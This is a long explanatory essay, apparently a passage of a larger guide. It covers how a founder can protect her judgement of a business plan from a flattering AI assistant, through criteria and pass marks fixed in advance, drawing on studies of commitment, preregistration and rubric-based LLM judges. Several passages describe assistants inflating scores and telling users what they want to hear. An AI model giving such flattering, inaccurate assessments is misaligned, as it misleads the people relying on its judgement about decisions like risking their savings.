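Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment is the closest thing to a test of the founder's defence outside AI. Some of the 117 participants assessed an applicant for police chief in the usual way. Others rated the importance of various hiring criteria before seeing the applicant, so their ratings couldn't depend on whether the applicant was a man or a woman. That left open whether their later verdicts would follow the criteria they had stated, or whether they would find another way to choose the candidate they preferred.

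Men's average ratings of the applicant were as follows.

| | Male applicant | Female applicant | Advantage to the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commitment | 6.06 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| Criteria rated first | 5.07 | 5.31 | −0.24 |

When men had not rated the criteria first, they preferred the male applicant by 1.53 points. When they had, they rated the woman 0.24 points higher. A little over half of this 1.77-point change came from lower ratings for the man, and the rest came from higher ratings for the woman. The founder has only one plan to judge, so the drop in the favourite's rating is the part that resembles her situation.

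This result is encouraging, but it comes from very few people. Participants were men or women, assessed a male or female applicant, and either committed to criteria or didn't, which makes eight groups of about 15 people each. The table compares only the men. The test of whether commitment changed the size of the bias (the interaction) gave p = .04. If commitment had no effect on the bias, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in 25.

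Results that only just pass the conventional threshold of p < .05 often fail to replicate. Even if the true effect were as large as the measured one, a repeat with the same number of people would pass the threshold only about 54% of the time. The true effect is likely to be smaller, because small experiments reach the threshold mainly when chance has exaggerated the difference. A single experiment of this size therefore justifies running a bigger one, but gives a poor estimate of how much commitment helps.

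### The bigger hiring study

In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reported a much larger test of the original bias. They combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments with materials from a 2007 study by Uhlmann and Cohen, and found a bias in the opposite direction. Male evaluators slightly favoured the female applicant for police chief, by 0.128 standard deviations, and female evaluators showed no consistent preference.

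Before the team released its findings, 184 of 194 researchers surveyed predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. Their average forecast was an advantage to men of 0.357 standard deviations. The team considered several explanations for the reversal and found most support for the idea that participants had learned to recognise what such studies test. People who had taken part in similar research tended to favour the woman, possibly because they were wary of appearing sexist.

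The study also failed to find the mechanism on which the defence depends. On the whole, evaluators did not shift their hiring criteria toward applicants of either sex, but those who considered themselves highly objective built criteria that favoured women. In 2005, the evaluators who bent their criteria toward men also had more confidence in their own objectivity than the others did. Together, these results are weak evidence that people who trust their own objectivity bend criteria toward whichever candidate they prefer, and that only the preference has changed since 2005. The pattern comes from a subgroup, and the two studies agree on it only if one ignores the direction of the bias.

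The bigger study, by Tierney and colleagues, did not repeat the commitment experiment, which is the important part for the founder. One of its two interventions made participants feel objective, and the other either affirmed or threatened their sense of who they were. Neither had evaluators settle the criteria before they met the applicant. No large repeat of the commitment condition appears to have been published since, so after more than twenty years the finding still rests on the original 117 people.

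The reversal doesn't show that commitment is useless, because commitment can't remove a bias from an experiment in which men no longer favour the male applicant. But the reversal does make the original numbers harder to rely on. The 1.53-point gap that commitment seemed to close may have been partly due to chance, or may have been specific to that time.

### Choosing a method before seeing the results

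Ebersole's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, provides better evidence. It began with predictions rather than standards. Participants attempted a hard set of anagrams. Some said beforehand how well they expected to do, and others said afterwards what they had expected. Those asked beforehand gave expectations further from their actual performance, and they revised their beliefs about their verbal ability more than those asked afterwards.

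Ebersole found this effect in two versions of the experiment, and it was strongest among people who had directly tested their own predictions. The larger gap between prediction and outcome seemed to explain it, while shifting memories of how people had first rated their verbal ability did not. A founder who reads a glowing reply before asking herself what she had expected would probably remember expecting something close to it. If she had written down a 4 for demand beforehand, she would notice that the assistant's 7 needs explaining.

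But noticing the gap may not help her. It made sense for participants to revise their beliefs toward their anagram results because the task gave them a real measurement, which an assistant's inflated score is not. If predicting in advance makes people revise their beliefs more in response to new evidence, it could lead a trusting founder to believe the flattery more. How far participants revised their beliefs was also related to how valid they considered the task. By the same reasoning, writing down her expectations would help the founder only if she asks what the assistant's score is based on.

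The dissertation's final experiment is closer to the use of criteria. Parents and people who expected to have children read about studies of whether children do better in home care or day care. Some studies used random assignment, in which chance decides which group each child belongs to. Others used statistical matching, in which researchers compare children in the two kinds of care who are otherwise alike. The studies reached different conclusions, so anyone who disliked a result could dismiss it by objecting to the method. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned the results.

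Participants who had not made that commitment rejected the methods and findings of studies that contradicted what they already believed about child care. Among those who had, prior beliefs did not predict how they evaluated the evidence, and they revised their beliefs more. Ebersole had preregistered the prediction, which makes a chance result less likely than in the hiring experiment. This is the clearest evidence that choosing a standard before seeing the results can keep people to it afterwards.

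The participants' standard was unusually hard to bend, though. They chose between two named methods, and each study plainly used one or the other. Someone who had declared random assignment superior couldn't later decide that a matched study was randomized. The founder's standard is easier to bend, because she can keep the 0.5 weight she gave to demand and still persuade herself that lukewarm interviews deserve a score of 6.

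### Beliefs and wishes

People usually hope that what they believe is true, so it is hard to tell whether belief or hope is bending their judgement. An earlier experiment by Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) tried to separate the two by studying people who believed that home care was better for children but planned to put their own children in day care. They favoured whichever research method suggested that day care was just as good, so their wishes seemed to outweigh their beliefs.

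Tierney and colleagues used the data from Ebersole's day-care experiment to look for the same pattern in a much larger sample and found the reverse. Conflicted parents, who had reason to hope for an answer they didn't believe, judged the studies according to their beliefs. Parents were also no more biased than people who only expected to have children, although the question mattered more immediately to parents. Since wishes did not influence judgments in these data, commitment could not reduce their influence.

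This leaves a gap in the case for the defence, since flattery works by telling people what they want to hear. One founder may be sure that her plan is good, so a kind reply confirms her belief. Another may suspect that nobody will pay to have knives sharpened but badly want to hear otherwise, perhaps because she has already resigned from her job. Ebersole's result is some reason to expect that choosing a standard early will help the confident founder, but it isn't evidence either way about the worried one, whose position is like that of the parents in conflict.

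The re-analysis also has limits. Tierney and colleagues chose these comparisons after Ebersole had collected the data, and they acknowledge that beliefs and desires are hard to measure accurately. A parent who says she believes in home care may not be entirely sure, and one who plans to use day care may not care much what research says about it.

In research on politics, people's preferences play a larger role. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto ran four experiments with a total of 4,010 participants. Political partisans rated the quality of a scientific study bearing on a political question, some before they knew its results and others afterwards. The early ratings served as an impartial benchmark because those raters couldn't mark the study down for an unwelcome result they hadn't seen. Compared with that benchmark, people who knew the results gave biased ratings, and their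 preferences and prior beliefs each contributed independently to the bias.

Ratings made in advance escape the bias almost automatically in this design. A more informative test is whether an early rating still matters once the person learns the result. According to Celniker's dissertation on the same experiments, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, it does. Rating a study's quality first affected how credible people found politically unwelcome results and how they revised their beliefs in response. This partly fills the gap left by the day-care data, because wishes did bias people's judgement in these experiments.

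The same dissertation found that people marked down studies whose results they disliked much more clearly than they marked up studies whose results they liked. If feedback works in a similar way, a written standard may help the founder more against her own readiness to dismiss criticism than against praise. Even flattering assistants give some criticism, as the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did. If the founder has written that demand counts for half of the verdict, she will find it harder to skip the one sentence about her lukewarm interviews. But she can't get that information from her standard if the assistant leaves it out.

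### Before drafting, or only before the feedback?

In all of these experiments, people fixed something before they knew a fact that would later tempt them. The experiments differ in what people fixed, what they didn't know, and how closely they resemble the founder's case.

| Setting | What people fixed | What they did not yet know | Nearest part of the founder's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uhlmann and Cohen, hiring | Importance of each criterion | Who the applicant was | Weights |
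| Ebersole, day care | The more valid research method | What the studies had found | Weights |
| Celniker and Ditto, politics | The quality of a particular study | What that study had found | A score |
| Ebersole, anagrams | Their expected performance | How they would do | An expected score |
| Founder with a finished plan | Weights and pass mark | What the assistant will say | – |

None of the experiments had people commit to a pass mark, so that part of the defence rests on analogy. A more serious difference, shown in the last row, is that the hiring evaluators set their criteria before they saw the applicant, whereas a founder with a finished plan already knows what she will be judging. She may not know what the assistant will say, but she can guess quite well how her plan would fare under any standard she writes.

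The arithmetic shows how much this knowledge is worth to her. Her plan deserves 3 for demand and 8 for both clarity and novelty. If w is the weight on demand, then

V = 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

The plan reaches 7 if w is 0.2 or less and fails otherwise. She could bias the weights without doing this calculation, just by feeling as she chooses them that too much emphasis on demand would be unfair to a plan like hers. The assistant could then apply her standard honestly and still give her the wrong answer.

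She would have been less tempted to make the same choice before she had interviewed anyone, because she couldn't have known whether a low weight for demand would raise or lower the plan's total. If demand had turned out to be a 9, cutting its weight from 0.5 to 0.2 would have lowered the total from 8.5 to 8.2. The relevant cut-off is therefore when she learns how the plan is likely to score. She learns this about clarity when she has a draft, and about demand when she hears what potential customers think, which may be weeks before she starts writing.

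Criteria written before drafting come closest to what the hiring evaluators did. Unlike criteria written later, they can also guide the work. A founder who has already given half the weight to demand may spend an extra week on interviews instead of polishing her prose. But she writes them when she knows least about the business, so she may leave out something that only becomes obvious once she tries to explain how the service would run. She may also write the plan to satisfy her list and neglect whatever it omits.

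Criteria that a writer sets after drafting but before getting feedback guard against the assistant's enthusiasm, but not against her own enthusiasm for the draft. Self-evaluation research by Dunning and his colleagues suggests that writing the criteria down doesn't solve this problem. In one of their experiments, participants listed the evidence and criteria they were using before they rated themselves, but this didn't make their ratings any less flattering. Ratings fell when participants had to use a list that someone else had written.

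A founder who already has a draft could act on that finding by using someone else's criteria. She might ask a friend who has run a business, but hasn't read the plan, what any subscription service should show before it asks strangers for money. She could also use an investor's published checklist if she adopts all of it. If she picked the items she liked from three checklists, her knowledge of the plan would guide her choices and bring back the problem. The evidence for borrowing criteria comes from people rating their own traits and abilities rather than their written work, but the temptation to choose favourable criteria is much the same in both cases.

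If nobody else can supply the criteria, she can test her own on a different plan. Suppose a competitor has keen customers but an unoriginal idea, and its plan scores 9 for demand, 8 for clarity and 3 for novelty. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, that plan gets 1.8 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 5.7 and fails, while her own passes with 7. If she would still rather invest her savings in the competitor, her weights don't reflect what she believes about businesses. No experiment supports this check, but it makes her apply the standard to a case where her pride isn't involved, which puts her in roughly the position of the hiring evaluators before they saw the applicant.

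### From silent evidence to a talking assistant

No published trial appears to have asked people to write criteria, consult an AI assistant about their own work and then judge that work. The closest is the programming experiment by Bo and colleagues, in which students wrote down guesses about the answer rather than standards for judging it. Any claim that the defence works against AI feedback is therefore an inference from the experiments on hiring, child care and politics.

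The weakest step in that inference concerns persuasion, because the commitment experiments can't show whether a written weight survives an argument against it. Participants judged job applications or research summaries, and had to resist only their own inclination to change the standard. No one gave them a reason to change it, whereas an assistant can give several. If the founder says that demand counts for half, the assistant may reply that early customers rarely know what they want, and that weighting demand so heavily would have ruled out many successful companies. She may find this convincing, and it may be true.

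Conversation might help in one respect, because a founder may have to tell the assistant "I am lowering the weight on demand from 0.5 to 0.2". Evaluators in the hiring study never had to explain a change of criteria to anyone. But the founder will only have to explain hers if she keeps the note in front of her and scores the plan against it. If she just reads the reply and asks herself how she feels about the plan now, she is doing what Simon and colleagues' students did when they rated the arguments a second time, and their earlier ratings didn't stop them from changing their answers.

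## What makes a commitment to oneself hold

The founder has to stick to her note even when she would rather ignore it. The most useful evidence on how to make such a commitment hold comes from research on self-control. People have long tried to commit themselves to avoiding drink, cigarettes and overspending, and economists have measured how often they succeed.

### Hard and soft commitments

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster used Ulysses tied to the mast as the model of a person who is weak and knows it. A rational sailor could have listened to the song and sailed on. Ulysses didn't trust himself to do that, so he had himself tied up so that his wishes at the time would make no difference. For Elster, binding oneself means making a decision now in order to make a later decision more likely, by starting some process in the outside world. This excludes resolutions,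 however firm, so a smoker can bind himself by throwing out his cigarettes but not by merely resolving not to smoke.

Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, says people can bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying access to it or keeping themselves from learning that it exists. A commitment is hard if it removes the option, as the ropes did for Ulysses. It is soft if it leaves the option open but attaches something to it, such as a penalty, a witness or a record. Schelling (1984), in *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, recommends handing over your car keys, which is a hard commitment. He also suggests owing $100 to a politician you despise for any cigarette you smoke without a day's notice, which is soft because you can still smoke and pay.

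The founder's note barely counts as self-binding by Elster's 1979 definition. Writing 0.5 beside demand starts no process outside her own head, and the note will affect her later decision only if she looks at it and cares what she wrote. If she sends it to a friend who has promised to ask about it next week, she starts an external process that she can't entirely stop.

Schelling (1982) explains in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that in America a person can't make a legally binding promise to herself. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who has promised herself never to smoke can let herself off whenever she wants a cigarette. A person also can't contract with a weight-loss camp to hold her against her will. People who want the law to hold them to a commitment must find another party with its own interest in the bargain, as recruits do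 when they enlist in the army partly to learn discipline.

A hard commitment also needs an event that somebody else can verify. Suppose the founder hands her savings to her sister, who must keep them until the plan reaches a score of 7. If the founder scores the plan herself, she can get the money back by scoring it generously. But her sister could check for the thirty deposits that the rubric requires for a demand score of 6. The founder could therefore make a hard commitment to the demand requirement, but her scores for clarity and novelty would still depend on somebody's opinion.

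### Why some people want a commitment and others don't

Hearing the Sirens may have changed what Ulysses preferred without making him lose his reason. In that case, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek points out, giving in would be rational under orthodox theory, because Ulysses would be acting on his strongest preference at the time. Elster advises people who foresee a change in their preferences to use a commitment device, as they would against a weakness they foresee, but people who don't see the change coming can't follow this advice.

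Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, illustrate the difference between naive and sophisticated people with examples adapted from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin. To people with present bias, effort required today feels b times as large as it is. Suppose b is 2 and a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, writing it that day feels like 2 units, while writing it on Friday looks like 1.5. A naive worker waits, sure that she will write it on Friday. On Friday, writing it feels like 3 and Saturday looks like 2.25, so she waits again. A sophisticated worker expects on Thursday that she will be just as biased on Friday and would put the report off until Saturday. She therefore compares 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday, and writes the report on Thursday.

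Foresight alone doesn't always prevent delay. If the report is due on Friday, on Thursday both workers compare a cost of 2 for writing it that day with 1.5 for waiting, and both wait. The sophisticated worker can avoid this only by committing herself in advance. On Wednesday both days lie in the future, so she sees the true costs, 1 and 1.5, and wants something to hold her to Thursday. A fine for waiting would work if it were larger than 0.5, which is how much better waiting will look on Thursday. The naive worker sees no need for a fine, because she believes she will write the report on Thursday anyway.

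In this example, someone who is only partly right about herself ends up worst off. A worker who thinks her b is 1.6 will calculate on Wednesday that a fine of just over 0.1 is enough. Suppose she sets it at 0.2. On Thursday she compares 2 with 1.7, waits, and bears a total cost of 1.7, when it would have been 1.5 without the fine.

People's willingness to guard against flattery depends on foresight, much as it does with present bias. A founder who expects to see through a compliment has no reason to spend an hour weighting criteria. Most of the programming students in Bo and colleagues' study didn't notice the flattery, so the people who need written criteria may often be the ones who see no point in writing them.

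Even people who do see the danger may not act on it. In *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment*, Fath (2020) tested whether people would avoid potentially biasing information when they had nothing to lose by avoiding it. In his first study, 804 participants watched a short video of someone playing a pattern-matching game and estimated how often the player was right (the true figure was 69%). Some participants could first choose to read a profile of the player, which included a score of 40% on an unrelated maths task, and 48% of them did. Their estimates averaged 64.4%, compared with 70.4% among those who declined. The gap was nearly the same among other participants, who had no choice about whether they saw the profile, so the profile itself seems to have lowered the estimates.

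Across eight studies, participants often chose to see potentially biasing information while acknowledging that they shouldn't and that it would probably bias them. Fath proposes that people do this because they are curious, think more information is always better, or believe they are immune to bias. More participants chose not to see the information when he had them reflect before choosing. A founder is bound to be curious about what the assistant thinks of her plan, so she would do better to decide how she will use its reply before she asks.

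### What happened when people bound themselves

The best-known experiments on commitments to oneself concern deadlines. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002), 51 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose their own due dates for three short papers, with a penalty of 1% of the grade for each day late. They had no practical reason to choose early dates, since they could hand papers in early anyway and would get no feedback before the end of the course. Yet only 27% set all three deadlines for the last day. Students in another section, who were given evenly spaced deadlines, averaged 88.8 on the papers, against 85.7 for those who chose their own. Many people evidently wanted to bind themselves, but they chose less effective deadlines than an outsider did.

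In a second study, Ariely and Wertenbroch paid 60 students to find planted errors in three dull texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came next, and those with only a final deadline found the fewest. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (2024) repeated the study with 120 participants and twice the pay, but deadlines made no detectable difference to errors found, days late or earnings. Participants still seemed to want commitment, as 37 of the 40 who could set their own deadlines did so for the first two texts.

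The replicators also found odd patterns in the original data. All 60 original participants submitted all three texts, while 51 of the 120 in the replication submitted none. In the replication, people who found many errors in one text nearly always found many in the others, with correlations of at least 0.82. In the original data, those correlations were mostly weak, and some were negative. The replicators acknowledge that more than twenty years had passed and that they had to change some details, such as having participants work on a computer. Still, the journal that published the original study has also published the replication, and the proofreading result is no longer good evidence that self-set deadlines improve people's work.

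Contracts involving money have a better record. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered clients a locked savings account. Clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw anything until they reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its only advantage was the restriction. Clients with the right documents could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but none did in the first six months.

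The same bank later offered smokers a softer contract, which Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) evaluated in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the bank gave their money to charity. On average, they put about a fifth of a month's income at risk. *When Commitment Fails* reports another experiment in the Philippines, on a product that had savers commit to regular instalments and choose their own penalty for defaulting. Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the same title gives the share who accepted.

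| Commitment | Share who accepted | Effect of the offer | Share of signers who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28.4% of 710 | After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group | Not applicable |
| Deposit against smoking (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise nicotine test after a year | 66% |
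| Instalments with a self-chosen penalty (*When Commitment Fails*) | 27% | Large increase in bank savings | 55% |

The table compares everyone who received an offer with people who received none, so the effects don't depend on more determined people signing up. The effects are real but modest in absolute terms. The 81 points came to about $8 per client, and only about one smoker in nine signed the contract. Two of the smoking researchers disclosed ties to a company offering commitment contracts online.

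Some results fit the theory about foresight. Before the bank made its offer, Ashraf and colleagues asked clients to choose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were more likely to open the locked account. The pattern for men was similar but too weak to be sure of. The savers who defaulted on their instalments seem to resemble the worker who thought her b was 1.6. *When Commitment Fails* presents evidence suggesting that people who were partly aware of their weakness chose penalties too small to overcome it.

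Breaking one of these contracts is easier to notice than departing from the founder's list. A smoker who lights a cigarette knows he has broken his promise, and a urine test can confirm it. The founder can break hers without realising it, by scoring her plan too generously. She may also come to think that the original weight on demand was a mistake, and none of these contracts had to withstand a change of mind about what counts as success.

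### Which self should decide?

A commitment assumes that the earlier self judges better than the later one. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students about Homer's story, "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" The crew have two contradictory orders from the same captain, and the later order would normally replace the earlier.

Some psychiatric patients face a real version of this problem. A person uses a Ulysses contract to bind a later self whose judgement she expects to be worse. In the psychiatric form, also called a self-binding directive, someone with an illness such as bipolar disorder asks, while well, to be treated during a future episode, and tells her doctors to disregard the refusal she expects to give then. Dutch law has recognised these directives since 2008. In 1982, Schelling used Jekyll and Hyde to describe the American position. Dr Jekyll could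 ask an institution to lock him up for his own good, but it had to let him out once Mr Hyde asked to leave.

Many patients side with the earlier self. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people in Britain who reported the diagnosis, and 82% endorsed the directives. Most of the supporters explained that they know from experience that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Many have overspent or wrecked friendships during earlier episodes. Elster, as Schelling reports, adds a more general reason. Usually only one of the two selves plans to restrain the other, while the other thinks only about the present episode. Elster takes this difference as a basis for treating the planner as the authentic self.

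The first argument for the later self is that she is the one who will undergo the treatment. Schelling illustrates this with a film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he began to doubt whether his thanks would prove them right. Someone who isn't facing the iron can easily be brave about it, and someone who has survived it no longer has to endure the pain. He concluded that he had no way of weighing an hour of agony against a life, and that in approving of the sailors he was simply taking sides.

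In the British survey, 12% of respondents rejected self-binding directives. Some of them defended the validity of their thinking when unwell, and some regarded forced treatment as a violation of human rights. Others had practical worries. Someone has to decide that the episode has begun, and a doctor who wrongly decides that it has will force treatment on a person who has merely changed her mind.

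The earlier self has the better claim when there is independent evidence that the later one judges worse. A patient may have such evidence in a history of episodes and a doctor who can recognise the next one. The founder has nothing comparable. After half an hour with an assistant, she may have been flattered or may have learned something about subscription businesses, and the two can feel the same to her. She therefore has less reason than the patient to forbid herself any change. It suits her better to let herself change a weight as long as she leaves the old one visible and writes down why.

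### Preregistration

Science offers the largest body of experience with criteria written in advance. A researcher who preregisters a study posts a plan to a registry, which records the date and keeps the original. The plan gives the hypothesis, the number of participants, the grounds for excluding anyone and the analysis that will count as the test. Suppose a researcher studies something that has no effect and can try ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of them appears to succeed is

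1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A researcher who tries several analyses and reports whichever one works raises her chance of a false positive above the usual 5%. If she names one analysis beforehand and keeps to it, the chance stays at 5%. Similarly, a founder who commits to one set of weights for her criteria can't try several until her plan passes.

In a stricter version, the Registered Report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the researcher collects any data, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided the researcher follows the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

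Fixed criteria can't explain the whole difference. Journals often reject ordinary studies that find nothing, and researchers often don't submit them, so the 96% is high partly because these studies go unpublished. Many of the Registered Reports were also attempts to repeat earlier findings, some of which the researchers may have doubted from the start.

Preregistration looks much less impressive without the reviewers and the promise to publish. In *Preregistration in practice*, Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered group, and found neither. The preregistered studies tended to have larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed. The plans may have helped people do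 better work even where they didn't make the verdicts stricter, and the founder's criteria may help her in the same way if she writes them before she drafts.

One explanation is that researchers don't follow their plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 early preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* against their posted plans. Only two had no deviations. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. The undisclosed changes mostly concerned sample sizes, participant exclusions and statistical analysis. Some were probably sensible responses to unexpected problems, but readers couldn't have known about them without looking up the plan. Most of these researchers left some changes unmentioned even though they had published their plans under their own names and received a badge for doing so.

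Results from medicine are more encouraging. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 57% showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 8% of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things also changed between the two periods. Better standard care, for instance, may have left new treatments less room to show a benefit.

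### How firmly can a private list hold?

The founder's list binds her less than any of the commitments in these studies, because it has no penalty, nobody else reads it, and she can rewrite it in a minute without leaving a trace. Ariely and Wertenbroch suspected that deadlines students set privately would be "more pliant and less effective" than those they announced to the instructor, though they didn't test this. She could strengthen her list in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

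The easiest safeguard is a timestamp. If she emails the list to herself before opening the conversation, she can't later misremember having given demand 0.3. Claesen and colleagues could detect departures from researchers' plans only because dated plans existed. But the dates didn't prevent the departures, and few people will audit themselves as carefully as Claesen and colleagues audited strangers.

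The evidence for having a witness is stronger, although none of it comes from people judging their own work. Giné and colleagues cite two studies in which social pressure increased saving, one where a bank employee collected deposits and one in Chile where peers monitored one another. Registered Reports rely on reviewers who have seen the plan. But the smoking contract also put money at risk, and Registered Reports also guarantee publication, so the results don't show how much a witness achieves alone. The founder could send her list to a friend and agree to send the scored version by Friday. The assistant would be a poor witness, because the agreeableness she is guarding against would incline it to accept her reasons for changing the list.

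The main argument for writing down an exact pass mark comes from Schelling, who advises people to set themselves rules with bright lines, clear definitions and no exceptions. If the pass mark is 7, a total of 6.6 clearly fails. The nearest evidence comes from the heart-disease trials, where registration required researchers to name the outcome that would decide whether a treatment had worked. The savings experiment might have provided a closer test. Ashraf and colleagues suspected that a target amount would bind people more firmly than a target date, but clients chose freely between the two, so a comparison would partly reflect differences between the people who chose each.

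Schelling considers delay the main way legal systems protect people from their own impulses, as when a legislature must read a bill twice. Delay works against moods that fade before the wait is over. The founder could rule that no change to her weights takes effect until the next morning, when the pleasure of being called original may have worn off. But the assistant's arguments will still be on the screen in the morning, and an instruction to delay didn't stop the students in Simon and colleagues' experiment from shifting their ratings.

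The founder could also put money at stake, as the smokers did. If she owed her friend $100 whenever the plan failed, she would have another reason to score it generously, and her friend would have no equivalent of the smokers' urine test to check the score. It would be safer to owe the $100 if she didn't send the scored list by Friday, whatever the total. Her friend can verify whether the list arrived, and inflating a score wouldn't save the founder any money.

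## Giving the assistant a fixed scoring rubric

Even if the founder keeps her weights and her pass mark, generous scores can still make the plan pass. The obvious source of scores is the assistant she is already talking to. She could paste in her rubric, with its description of what earns each score, and ask for a number on each criterion instead of an opinion of the whole plan. Research on automated grading shows that a good rubric can make a language model's scores more consistent. Researchers have barely tested whether it also stops the scores from rising when the user hopes for good news.

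### How a language model applies a rubric

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. It receives the task, the rubric, the work and instructions about the form of the reply as one long text. It then writes its reply, including the score, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The rubric makes some scores more likely than others, but it doesn't determine the score. Anything else in the conversation can also change which scores are likely, including the founder's remark that she has resigned from her job.

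Studies differ in what they ask an AI judge to return. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) asked for a score from 0 to 5, a decision to accept or reject, and a written reason. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) asked for only five whole numbers. The founder should ask for reasons, because she will need to check them, but she can work out the weighted total herself. That way the assistant never has to see her weights or pass mark, so it can't calculate how many points the plan still needs.

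### The value of an official answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which parts of a rubric matter. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers. With full rubrics, differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. More expensive models graded no better.

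For twelve of the questions, Lin then removed the criteria and the descriptions of each level but kept the official answer where the examiners had published one. This made little difference. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria. When Lin also removed the official answer, leaving the judges with nothing to compare answers against, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, which would be about 0.7 on the founder's ten-point scale.

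This is a problem for the founder, because there is no published correct answer for a business plan. The essays in Lin's study resemble her plan more than the physics questions do, and they gave the least encouraging result. Even with a rubric of 26 levels, the judges' scores for the six essays on a question differed by no more than 4% of full marks. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin couldn't tell which, because no human had marked the essays. If the judges couldn't tell them apart, nearly every competently written plan would score much the same on a detailed rubric for clarity.

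She can partly make up for the missing answer by writing one. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that reordering or relabelling a rubric's levels shifted scores, and it recommends giving the judge an example that deserves full marks where one is available. For demand, the founder could write the paragraph she hopes to put in her plan in a year's time, including the number of subscribers and how long they have stayed.

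### RULERS: a locked checklist with quoted evidence

Pasting a rubric into a chat doesn't guarantee consistent scores. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), students liked an AI tool that tied its ratings to their teachers' criteria, but some at one school noticed that unchanged work got different scores. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) say such problems arise partly because the model interprets the rubric afresh each time. Their system, RULERS, has three stages.

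In the first stage, a model turns the rubric into a checklist, which had 20 items in the tests, and adds descriptions of the score boundaries and rules about what counts as evidence. The model might write a different checklist another time, so the program saves one version and uses it for every text. It also computes a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character of the checklist. The founder's dated email to herself would serve much the same purpose.

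In the second stage, the program numbers the sentences of the text, and the judge gives each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The judge also has to quote sentences that support its decisions, and the program checks that each quotation really appears in the text. If the n items under one heading receive decisions d₁ to dₙ, the raw score is

μ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / 2n

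which the program converts to whatever scale the rubric uses. Suppose the founder divides demand into five items: she has interviewed at least fifteen potential customers, most of them said they would subscribe, strangers have left deposits, early customers have stayed for three months, and a similar service has sold at her price. Her lukewarm interviews earn 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. That makes μ = 3/10, or 3 on her ten-point scale.

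An assistant would need three more points to raise the demand score to 6. It could get one by counting lukewarm replies as promises to subscribe. The other two would have to come from deposits, returning customers or a similar service's sales, and the plan has no sentence about any of these that the assistant could quote. The assistant can still be generous, but it has to do so in a particular item, where the founder can see it.

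The quotation check confirms only that a sentence is in the plan, not that the sentence is true or that it justifies a 2. A short quotation also can't support a score for qualities such as tone or overall flow. For these, RULERS accepts a general statement with some representative passages, and for the most subjective criteria it lowers its confidence or calls for human review. Much of the founder's clarity criterion would probably fall into these groups.

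In the third stage, RULERS compares its raw scores with human scores for 200 texts. It fits a regression to the human scores, then adjusts its own so that the two distributions match. If a judge is too lenient across the board, this adjustment lowers its scores.

Hong and colleagues tested the system on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts that describe structured data. The table shows how closely the system's scores agreed with human scores when GPT-4o mini was the judge. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

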